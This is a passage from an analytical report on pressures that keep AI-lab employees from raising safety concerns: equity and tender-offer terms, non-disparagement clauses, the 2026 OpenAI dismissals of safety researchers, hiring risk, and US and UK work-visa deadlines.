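OpenAI remains private, so its former employees still depend on the share sales it arranges. The December 2024 offer was more generous to them than earlier ones, which had made it harder for former staff to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, who had left OpenAI to start a rival, seemed to qualify. But the offer still gave current employees priority, six months after OpenAI had promised equal participation. If money ran short, only former employees' sales would be reduced. OpenAI could say it kept its promise only by reading "equally" narrowly, to mean that everyone got the same price and the same $10 million limit.

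OpenAI has not published its full equity terms, which may have changed when it restructured in 2025. If it kept the right to buy back equity, it could harm a critic even if it paid her a fair price. For example, if OpenAI had forced her to sell in December 2024, she would have missed the later rise in the company's value, although some of that rise reflects money that investors have since put in.

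Anthropic also asked some employees not to criticise it, though it was less aggressive than OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in mid-2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had begun to remove the terms and would not enforce the old ones against former staff who raised safety concerns. Severance pay can still buy silence, but an employee who turns it down keeps the shares she has earned.

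SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had the harshest known terms. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, and could pay nothing for them if it had fired her for cause. It could also bar current or former staff from its tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking its written policies. An employee who shows a document to an outside expert has probably broken a written policy, so SpaceX could use this rule to punish people who warn.

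SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to CBS News, so being excluded from a tender offer should matter much less to its staff now. Any right the company has to take back shares would still matter if it survived the listing. It is also unclear how far the old SpaceX terms ever applied to people who received their equity from xAI.

### What a stock market listing changes

Once a company lists its shares on a public market, former employees no longer need it to find them a buyer. They can sell through a broker at the market price, to buyers who don't know or care whether they have criticised the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, noted that the company's ordinary shares had never had a public market, and they began trading on one on 19 November.

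The company keeps some control over share sales at first. In the offering, only Anthropic and the shareholders it named in the prospectus could sell. Other insiders were subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing, which keeps them from putting too many shares on the market at once. *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for prospectuses, shows that staff shares may remain subject to vesting and lock-up agreements after a listing.

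In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic set out a lock-up that loosens in stages. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), a group that included current and former employees could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading. These shares were 10% of the group's locked-up holdings and worth about $26 billion at the listing price. More shares may become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, subject to further limits. If the final prospectus was dated 18 November, the day before trading began, those dates run from 15 December to 2 February 2027.

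These limits are still strict, but they differ from OpenAI's tender offers in ways that matter to a critic. Anthropic published the dates in advance, so a former employee can plan around them. The first-day limit applied to current and former staff together, with no stated priority for current staff. Once the last restriction ends, Anthropic won't be able to block a former employee's sale by leaving her off a list.

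A lock-up gives employees a reason to delay a warning, much as a vesting cliff does. An employee who discovers a danger in December may prefer to keep quiet until February, when she can sell more of her shares.

After a listing, current staff are also still less free to sell shares than former staff. Listed companies commonly forbid employees to trade in the weeks before results are announced. The preset selling schedules that Anthropic considered for all its employees would have restricted them further. But rules that apply to everyone are much less useful for punishing one person than a private decision about who may join a sale.

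### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind can't control when former employees sell their shares, but it can still forbid them to criticize the company. Its staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has been listed since 2004, so former employees can sell their vested shares whenever the market is open. DeepMind's UK employment contracts have contained a non-disparagement clause that lasts for life.

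Many staff apparently noticed the clause only in autumn 2026. Two researchers resigned in October over Google's military work, which led UK colleagues to check their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism of the* (2026). One of the two, research engineer Sofia Liguori, objected in particular to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government.

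Liguori first tried to persuade people inside the company. She wrote to her immediate colleagues in August 2025, after returning from maternity leave, and left the following year when she couldn't change executives' minds. She then spoke to the press despite the clause. *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) reports that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". A lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies could have harmed her far more than losing a job she was willing to leave, and she had a young child.

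The Washington Post reported the wider dispute on 3 November, after examining a contract and interviewing two employees. Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". This is only one person's reading of Google's motives, and large companies also copy old contract terms for years without thinking about them.

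A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson said Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. It has since changed its contracts for new hires. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the change removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment, so new staff may still be unable to criticise Google publicly while they work there.

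The protesters want Google to amend the contracts that existing staff have signed, and it has not done so. An executive's assurance gives staff some protection, because a court might hold Google to it and suing a critic after giving it would look terrible. But a later executive could change the policy, and a former employee would have to rely on a statement that may not have been addressed to her. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it.

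Even without an amendment, the clause is weaker than it looks, because UK law voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, including after she leaves. But much of what researchers might want to tell the public isn't a protected disclosure. Liguori's objection to military contracts was largely moral and political, and a researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may have no specific danger or breach of law to report.

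It is hard to tell how many people the DeepMind clause has silenced. Staff who had forgotten about it can't have kept quiet because of it, and it didn't stop Liguori. It may have frightened people only after her resignation made them read their contracts. OpenAI's release requirement may also have begun to frighten employees late, since they paid little attention to it until they were leaving and had weeks or days to decide.

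### Fairer rules for selling shares

The 2024 letter asked labs not to use equity that critics had already earned to punish them. A private company could meet this request by giving current and former staff equal access to share sales, giving up its discretion to exclude people, and letting an outside party run those sales.

Equal access would mean the same price, limit and deadline for current and former employees, and the same proportional cut if a sale is oversubscribed. A former employee could easily check this by comparing her terms with those of a friend who had stayed. Companies have a reason to favour current staff, since the chance to sell helps keep them from joining a rival. But they can use new grants to reward people for staying, without making those who have left wait longer for money they earned years ago.

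Limiting the company's discretion over who can sell probably matters more than equal terms, which don't help someone who is excluded from the sale. A lab could publish a short list of grounds for exclusion, such as a legal bar on the sale or a court's finding of fraud, and state that criticism and protected disclosures never count. It shouldn't be able to rely on its own finding of misconduct. Under terms like those SpaceX used, a company could exclude someone over a disputed accusation, like the one OpenAI made against the three researchers it fired in October 2026, before anyone independent had looked at the evidence.

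The same limits would have to apply to buybacks. If a company is barred from excluding a critic from a sale but can buy back all her shares whenever it likes, it can still cut her off from future gains. The company could agree to give up its buyback right once equity has vested, or to use it only on the same terms for every holder.

Outside firms already handle the paperwork for many private share sales. This alone doesn't protect employees who criticize the company, because a firm that works from the company's list will exclude anyone the company left off. To protect them, the firm would need the power to decide who qualifies under published rules and to hear appeals before the sale closes. Critics might also prefer to deal with a firm that has no interest in their opinions, although the company would normally pay its fees.

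The company would still decide whether to hold a sale. It could respond to a scandal by cancelling the next sale, which would punish hundreds of employees for what one of them had said and might turn them against her. An employee can't easily protect herself from that, and promising annual sales would be risky for the company because it might not find a buyer. A stock market listing would solve this problem more completely than any rule about tender offers, but employees can't make a company list its shares, and OpenAI has postponed its plans to do so.

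Rules about selling shares also don't affect a clause like DeepMind's. To undo such a clause, a company has to release current and former staff in writing from promises they have already made. OpenAI did this for most of its former employees in 2024, within days of the press finding out.

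## Fear of losing a career in a small industry

An employee with few or no shares can still lose her career by warning. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their senior people often know one another. If she falls out with one company, she may worry about what the others will hear.

Losing a career can mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Harm | What happens to her | What would show it |
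|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Her employer fires her because she warned | Colleagues who did the same thing, but had raised no concerns, kept their jobs |
| Blacklisting | Other employers refuse to hire her because she spoke out | A message or witness giving that reason, or critics getting fewer offers than equally qualified colleagues |
| Quiet penalties | She keeps her job but loses projects, access or her managers' trust | Records of assignments, computing budgets and reviews from before and after the warning |
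| Loss of frontier work | She can't continue research that only a few companies have the computers to support | Former lab researchers changing topic because they lack computing power or access to models |

An employee who warns can sue over a dismissal, and sometimes over a quiet penalty, but it is much harder to sue a company that never hired her. She can also lose access to frontier work without anyone treating her badly, because even a researcher who resigns on excellent terms loses it.

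### Few employers and shared circles

Labs could shut out a critic without a blacklist or any agreement among themselves. Suppose four other labs do the kind of work an engineer wants, and each has a 50% chance of turning her down because of her warning. The chance that all four refuse is about 6% if they decide independently, but 50% if they all call the same former manager and believe what he tells them.

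People move between these companies often, which makes such phone calls easy. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Jacob Coxon worked at both, and Neel Nanda went from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. A former employer may give only job titles and dates in a formal reference, but a former colleague can text a friend that the candidate was difficult. The candidate will probably hear only that the company chose somebody else.

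A hiring manager might also reject her without wanting to punish anyone. Even a manager who thinks she was right about her last employer may still wonder what secrets she would disclose about the next one. In discussing the 2024 letter, Mowshowitz warned that companies may stop hiring safety staff if they say they would reveal confidential information in an emergency.

Labs can overlook a bad parting when they want a researcher enough. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, announced that it had "parted ways" with its co-founder Barret Zoph. An hour later OpenAI announced that it had hired him (Drew, *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up*). Zoph was not a safety critic, so his case doesn't show how a lab would treat one.

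In Britain, an employment contract can delay a researcher's move to another lab. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's UK staff had non-compete clauses, which barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving. The company paid some of them during that period. English courts enforce such clauses only as far as an employer reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, but few people want to test that in court. California voids almost all of them, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a competitor immediately.

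A non-compete usually binds people who leave quietly as well as critics, so being bound by one isn't retaliation. It still adds to the career risk of giving a warning, because a researcher who returns after a year may find that her knowledge is out of date. An employer could also waive the clause for a friend and enforce it against a critic, though there is no public evidence that DeepMind has done this. If the employer seriously breaches her contract by dismissing her, the clause generally stops binding her, but a judge might need to confirm that before a rival would risk hiring her.

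### Projects, computers and trust

A manager who controls access to computers can damage a researcher's career without firing her. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing power. One person quoted there said work outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that description, saying that long-term research still took up most of the company's computing and investment and included hundreds of projects proposed by staff.

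Several senior researchers left OpenAI amid disputes over research direction and resources, according to the same article. They included Jerry Tworek, who had spent seven years at the company and had appealed for more computing power. The disputes were about research priorities, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI withholds computing power from people who warn. But if it did, outsiders would have trouble detecting it, because a proposal might also be rejected for being a poor use of expensive machines.

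Loss of trust is even harder to record. A safety researcher depends on colleagues to show her early results and mention problems before they reach a formal meeting. If they stop, her performance reviews may get worse because she did contribute less, even though she could not have prevented it. Joshua Achiam predicted this kind of exclusion in his reply to the 2024 letter, but Amanda Askell had experienced the opposite at Anthropic.

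### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

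The inquiry into the three researchers reportedly began after The Information wrote on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's new Astra model. The design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) takes this account from the Wall Street Journal.

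OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The company found that their chats with him had disappearing messages turned on, according to Constantin. Plenty of people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it looks suspicious to an investigator. Once the messages are deleted, neither the company nor the researchers can use them to show whether a leak happened.

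The company had other reasons to be nervous about secrets. A few weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

OpenAI first said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A spokesperson later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

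On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's story, and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that company policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak had thought the policies allowed him to talk closely with evaluators. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had support from board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared anything.

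Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove that access. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

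OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It repeated that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, called them a significant "breach of trust", and denied dismissing the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said its work depended on "a high degree of trust". In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and told staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

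Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Koch and his co-authors treat the dismissals as a betrayal of that promise. But a company can sincerely invite evaluators in and still require staff to share information only through approved channels. How to judge the dismissals depends on whether Korbak or Balesni went outside those channels, and whether anyone had told them clearly where the limits were.

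### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not published what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If the company has evidence that someone passed on a secret model design, most employers would have fired that person too. The firings would be much harder to justify if it has only an unexplained Signal setting and a grudge about METR.

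OpenAI announced the three dismissals together and described them in the same words, but opening an executive's email is quite different from talking to an evaluator. One of the three employees could have broken a serious rule while another did nothing wrong.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the researchers had shared, why sharing it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. American law generally does not protect disclosures to private groups, but such a promise would. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks the law is probably right not to protect them, though he withheld judgement on the dismissals.

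### Whether colleagues became more careful

The three researchers wrote that talk about their dismissals, inside and outside OpenAI, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work as they had before. The researchers had friends at the company and may well have known how colleagues felt. But they were also defending themselves, and their letter and posts don't identify any colleague who acted differently as a result.

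The research leader's memo is slightly better evidence that staff were worried, because executives don't usually reassure people about things nobody has asked about, but it doesn't show that anyone withheld a concern. Curi reported that some AI company employees continued to criticise company strategy openly that autumn. The people who spoke to Mills in November wanted anonymity, but they might have wanted it just as much in August.

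The first change would probably be small. An engineer who used to send METR a quick answer might now ask a lawyer first, or wait for the evaluator to ask again. An outside investigation could then take longer or miss something, though nobody would count this as a suppressed warning. OpenAI could check for this by comparing how often staff contacted evaluators and used its hotline before and after October, as long as it didn't identify anyone.

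### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, on similar grounds in April 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the dismissals. According to Silicon UK, they followed an internal investigation, and it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Internal politics is another possible explanation, because Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

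Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent six months earlier to three outside researchers for comments, after removing confidential details. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. It also accused him of not being forthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document. He said the HR department had formally warned him for sending his security memo to the board, and that investigators questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

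He was about to pass his vesting cliff, with nearly $1 million of equity at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. The company later told the New York Times that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported. If the accusation was true, OpenAI had good reason to act on it even though she had criticised a product, but if it was false, it could also make it harder for her to find another job, since a future employer might worry about alleged discrimination even more than about a leak.

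### Why outsiders can rarely tell

An employee who broke a rule may still have been fired in retaliation. Suppose 10% of a lab's staff have broken some rule about information, and a close look at their messages would reveal it. The company closely checks the messages of 5% of ordinary employees but 50% of those who have criticised it, and fires everyone it catches. An ordinary employee then has a 0.5% chance of being fired and a critic has a 5% chance, even though everyone the company fired had broken a rule.

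A gap like that could also have an innocent cause. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to reveal something they shouldn't, and a security team tracing a leak would naturally start with them. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need records that only the company has, showing how it chose whom to investigate and what it did about similar breaches by people who had never complained.

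A lab may have decent reasons to keep the details of a firing private. Explaining them publicly could reveal the secret the employee is accused of leaking, expose a coworker who complained, or provoke a defamation claim. The fired employee may also be unable to answer fully without disclosing confidential information. So the public gets two short, conflicting statements, and most people believe the side they already trusted.

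This uncertainty can frighten the remaining employees more than a harsh but clear rule would. If OpenAI had said that it fired Korbak for sending METR a certain type of file, his colleagues could stop sending such files and keep talking to METR. If they don't know what the offence was, cautious employees will avoid anything that might have been it. Wang described the message to staff as "you could be next, without being told why". She has a grievance, but the reasoning holds even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing her.

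Future employers don't know what happened either, because they can't inspect the evidence. A lab loses little by passing over someone accused of leaking and hiring another good candidate, so the accusation can keep that person from getting a job even if nobody at the old company contacts other labs. OpenAI could reduce this harm without publishing any secrets by giving each person a written reason and letting an outside reviewer check it.

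### What known critics did next

The later careers of well-known critics give some evidence of whether the industry blacklists people. The table includes two older cases from Google, because those critics have had longer to find new work. It also includes Izmailov, who wasn't known as a public critic but left under the same kind of accusation as Aschenbrenner.

| Person | How they left | What came next |
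|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models; she says Google fired her | Founded a nonprofit research institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Fired by Google in 2021, which cited breaches of its conduct and security rules | Joined Hugging Face |
| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its safety culture | Joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI in 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
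| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Fired by OpenAI in 2024 | Founded an investment fund |
| Pavel Izmailov | Fired by OpenAI in 2024 | Worked at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Left OpenAI in 2024, wanting more freedom to publish | Founded a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing |
| Mrinank Sharma | Resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a public warning | Said he hoped to study poetry |

Criticising an AI lab does not always end a career in the industry. Leike said publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and a direct competitor hired him (Fortune, 2024). The same competitor hired Izmailov despite the accusation of leaking. Nanda signed the 2024 letter by name and continued to work at Google DeepMind.

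But Anthropic had a reason to welcome Leike. Its founders had also left OpenAI, and hiring one of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers supported its claim to be the more careful company. A lab gains no such advantage from hiring someone who accuses the whole industry of recklessness, as Coxon did. A fairer test would be whether a lab hires someone who has criticised that lab or the whole industry.

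The table also omits most of the relevant people. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left within several months in 2024. Many probably found good jobs, and many may never have warned anyone. If one of them had complained internally and then failed three interviews, she might not know why, and no journalist would be following her career.

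The evidence that critics lose the chance to do frontier work is stronger than the evidence that labs blacklist them. Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress and Brundage works on auditing, and neither job requires a giant computing cluster. They may prefer this work, but a researcher who wants to study how the newest models behave during training can't do it by founding a small nonprofit. Even METR and Redwood Research, the evaluators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face break-in, had only six days of access.

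Working at such a nonprofit doesn't end her dependence on the labs either. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify dropping METR or giving evaluators much less access. An evaluator who publishes something harsh may therefore worry about her organisation's next project. Beth Barnes similarly recalled that labs could make life harder for critics and their collaborators. Sutskever avoided the problem by founding his own AI company, but very few people could raise the money to do that.

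### Fame as protection

A famous critic has advantages that a junior engineer lacks. Journalists return her calls, lawyers may take her case for the publicity, and donors may fund her next organisation. Her employer also knows that punishing her will make news. Leike and Sutskever were prominent scientists before they left OpenAI, so their reputations didn't depend on a reference from Altman.

OpenAI fired three researchers in October even though they were well known. All three had posted publicly in September about safety or about slowing the race between labs. Their fame may have helped them afterwards, since their case drew national press coverage and questions from Congress within a month. A data engineer who lost her job after a private complaint would probably have received neither.

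Publicity can also make it harder to find work. Any employer who searches for a well-known critic will find the dispute, and she can't easily avoid discussing it when she applies for an ordinary job. Someone who reported a problem in confidence and then left with a neutral reference might find work faster. The people whose careers are most at risk may be those between these two cases, whom every lab recognises as troublesome but no rival urgently wants to hire. There are too few public cases to tell how large that group is.

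### Defence funds, job guarantees and advice

A legal defence fund pays for lawyers when an employee can't. Nonprofits such as the Signals Network already help whistleblowers with legal costs in other fields. In the earlier example, doubling the engineer's chance of winning lowered her expected loss by only $72,000. A fund would also spare her the legal bills that the example left out, and an employer might hesitate to retaliate against someone who can afford to sue. But a fund couldn't make another lab hire her, and it would do little for a person whose disclosure the law doesn't protect.

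Guaranteeing her a job would help more. Suppose a nonprofit promised her two years of work at $200,000 a year if her employer fired her for warning, and she would otherwise have earned nothing in that time. Her loss from retaliation would fall from $2 million to $1.6 million. Her expected loss would fall by $240,000, from $1,128,000 to $888,000, which is more than three times what she gained from doubling her chance in court. Twenty such jobs would cost $4 million a year in pay.

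Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and the October dismissals show how hard that is. The money would arrive years late if the sponsor waited for proof of retaliation, but accepting every claim could let people collect who had really leaked secrets or mistreated a colleague. The sponsor could require a lawyer to review an employee's concern before she raises it, so that her eligibility wouldn't depend on the company's later explanation.

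Much of the funding for AI safety nonprofits comes from people close to the industry, and some of the new donors will be Anthropic employees giving away shares. A critic of Anthropic might reasonably wonder how secure her job would be at a nonprofit they fund. Taking such a job could also get her seen as a campaigner when she would rather remain a neutral expert. It would replace her salary but not her access to frontier models, which only another lab could offer.

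Confidential advice costs much less and can help before anything goes wrong. An adviser can tell an employee which reports the law protects, suggest a safer channel or persuade her that a worrying result has an ordinary explanation. Third Opinion, the anonymous question service, does part of this. Psst, a nonprofit that Amber Scorah co-founded, lets tech workers deposit information in an encrypted safe. Its lawyers can connect people who report similar problems, which makes their concern harder to dismiss as the complaint of one difficult person.

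If Korbak's account is right, advice would have been less useful to him, because he thought he was already using the proper channel. An outside lawyer can explain a statute but can't predict which informal practices a company will continue to tolerate. OpenAI's reported request to see personal phones raises a more practical problem. California generally forbids employers to demand an employee's private messages, but lets them ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee who has consulted an advice service on her own phone may have to either show her employer that conversation or refuse, and refusing could itself look like a breach of trust.

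## Dependence on a work visa

A US citizen whose lab fires her can take a year to find another job, but a colleague whose work visa the lab sponsors may have only 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor her. If she doesn't find one, she may have to leave the country, along with any relatives whose visas depend on hers. In the earlier model, this adds to her loss from retaliation, and back pay would do little to make up for it.

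### What follows a dismissal

Many foreign staff at American technology companies hold an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled work with a particular employer. When the job ends, the holder may normally stay for a grace period of up to 60 days. This period starts the day after her employment ends, usually counted from her last day of pay, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. Under the regulation, in the text on omb.report, she may not work during this time unless she has separate permission.

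She may not get the full 60 days. The period ends early if her permission to stay runs out first, and she can use it only once under each approved petition. Fragomen's *United States* (2026), an alert from an immigration law firm, adds that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or refuse the grace period, which it rarely did in the past, but that refusals have become more common in recent months. Officials decide whether the grace period applied only when they consider her next application, so she could find a new sponsor in seven weeks and then learn that it had not.

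The same deadline applies to someone who resigns in protest, though she can look for a sponsor before she hands in her notice.

An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker for any reason must tell immigration officials that her job has ended, and must offer to pay her fare home if it dismissed her early. Firing a visa holder automatically puts her right to stay at risk, so a company doesn't need to threaten her with deportation.

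To stay and keep working, she needs another employer to file a petition for her. An H-1B holder can usually start the new job as soon as the employer files, without waiting for approval, according to *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Before filing, the employer needs the Labor Department to certify paperwork about her pay and working conditions, which takes about a week. So in practice she needs a firm offer some time before day 60.

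If she has no offer, she can apply to stay on another basis, for example as a visitor or as a dependant on her husband's own visa. Some laid-off workers "wrongly assume" they must leave within 60 days, according to USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), a guidance page the immigration agency has since archived as out of date. But Temple University cautions in its list of these options that not all of them allow work. As a visitor she couldn't work, so she would need savings.

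A husband and children on dependants' visas lose their status when she loses hers. A husband who has a work permit as her dependant can generally keep working during the grace period, but if she doesn't find a new sponsor, the household may lose both incomes.

Dismissal can also set back a worker's progress toward a green card, which gives permanent residence and the right to work for almost anyone. For most employer-sponsored applicants, the Labor Department first certifies that the employer couldn't find a suitable American worker. The employer then petitions the immigration agency, and the worker applies for the card once one is available. How much a dismissed worker loses depends on which step she has reached.

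| Stage at dismissal | What she normally keeps |
|---|---|
| Labour certification still pending | Nothing; the next employer starts again |
| Employer's petition approved | Her place in the queue, but the next employer must repeat the first two steps |
| Her own application pending for at least 180 days | The application, if she finds a similar job |

A place in the queue is most valuable to people born in India or China, because the US limits how many green cards go to each country of birth every year. An Indian applicant can wait more than a decade. Some researchers file their own petitions, which a company can't withdraw, on the ground that they have extraordinary ability or that their work serves the national interest. A well-published AI researcher is more likely than most engineers to get one approved.

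### A researcher fired in December

A hypothetical researcher from India works for a San Francisco lab on an H-1B, and her husband has a work permit as her dependant. The government approved the lab's green card petition for her in March 2026, so she would keep her place in the queue if she lost her job. The lab fires her a week after she reports a danger to California's attorney general.

| Date | What happens |
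|---|---|
| Friday 4 December 2026 | The lab fires her and stops her pay |
| Saturday 5 December | Day 1 of the grace period; she can't work, but her husband can |
| Mid-December | The lab notifies immigration officials; hiring slows for the holidays |
| Monday 11 January 2027 | A rival lab offers her a job and its lawyers start the paperwork |
| Monday 25 January | The rival files its petition and she starts work |
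| Tuesday 2 February | Day 60; without a petition or another application, the family would have to leave |
| Spring 2027 | The rival begins a new labour certification for her green card |

She meets the deadline with eight days to spare. If the offer had come two weeks later, she would have missed it. The whistleblowers Dey and colleagues tracked took up to about a year on average to find new work, although a researcher whom several labs want could have an offer within days.

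The courts would probably not act in time. If she had a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and filed it the day she lost her job, the Labor Department would have until 2 June 2027 to decide it before she could go to federal court. Her grace period would have ended four months earlier. She could still pursue the claim from India, but if a judge ordered the lab to rehire her, she would need a visa before she could return. A temporary court order under SB 53 could help her more, if a judge granted it within weeks and it kept her employed.

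### Other American visas and the British route

Labs also employ people on the O-1, a visa for those with extraordinary ability, and recent graduates who work under their student visas. Google DeepMind's London staff may hold a British Skilled Worker visa.

| Route | Time to find new work | When the new job can start | A further difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Up to 60 days, if DHS allows it | When the new employer files | Six-year limit unless a green card is well under way |
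| O-1 | Up to 60 days, if DHS allows it | After the government approves the new petition | The new petition must again prove extraordinary ability |
| Student work authorisation | 90 days of unemployment in total, or 150 with the extension for science graduates | Once the job meets the programme's rules; a science extension also needs a new training plan | It lasts three years at most |
| UK Skilled Worker | Normally 60 days from the Home Office's letter | After the Home Office approves a new application | The new employer needs a sponsor licence |

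An O-1 holder is more exposed than an H-1B holder in one way, because she can't start a new job until the government approves the new employer's petition. But the O-1 has no annual limit, so she doesn't have to win a lottery, and the evidence that won her the visa may also support a green card application in her own name.

A recent graduate depends on her university for her visa and on her employer for experience and pay. The allowance counts all her time without work since she finished her studies, so if she took 70 days to find her first job, she would have only 20 left in her first year. She also eventually needs a longer-term visa, and usually asks her employer to apply for one. If the company is about to enter her in the H-1B lottery in March, she has a reason to avoid upsetting anyone there in the weeks before.

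Student rules are also getting tighter. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS publishes a rule to establish a fixed time-period of admission* (2026) describes a final rule of July 2026 that gives students a fixed period of stay, instead of letting them stay for as long as their studies and training last. Students who need longer will have to apply to the government. The proposal behind the rule would also have cut the time students can stay after they finish from 60 days to 30, according to NAFSA's *Trump Vance Administration Proposal to Replace Duration of Status* (2025).

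In Britain the 60 days normally start when the Home Office, the interior ministry, sends a letter shortening the visa. The employer has ten working days to report the dismissal and the letter can take weeks more, so a dismissed worker often has longer than she would in the US. Britain also offers a Global Talent visa that doesn't depend on any employer, so a DeepMind researcher who holds one keeps her right to stay if she loses her job.

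### Rules in December 2026

On 11 September 2026, DHS published a proposal to abolish the 60-day grace period, which has existed since 2017, and took comments until 10 November. DHS wants to restore a direct link between a worker's status and her job and to reduce administrative work, according to the official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). Affected workers would have to leave as soon as their jobs ended, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). The proposal covers H-1B and O-1 holders but not students, and it would take effect only after DHS issues a final rule and sets a date.

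DHS has a reasonable point that a temporary worker's visa exists because of a job. Its argument about administrative work is weaker. DHS counted more than 1.9 million applications since late 2017 in which officials might have had to check the grace period, but Shen objects that it doesn't show how many needed more than a quick look, or how much time abolishing the grace period would save. DHS accepts that some workers would lose income and some could face deportation proceedings. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because its members want to hire these workers.

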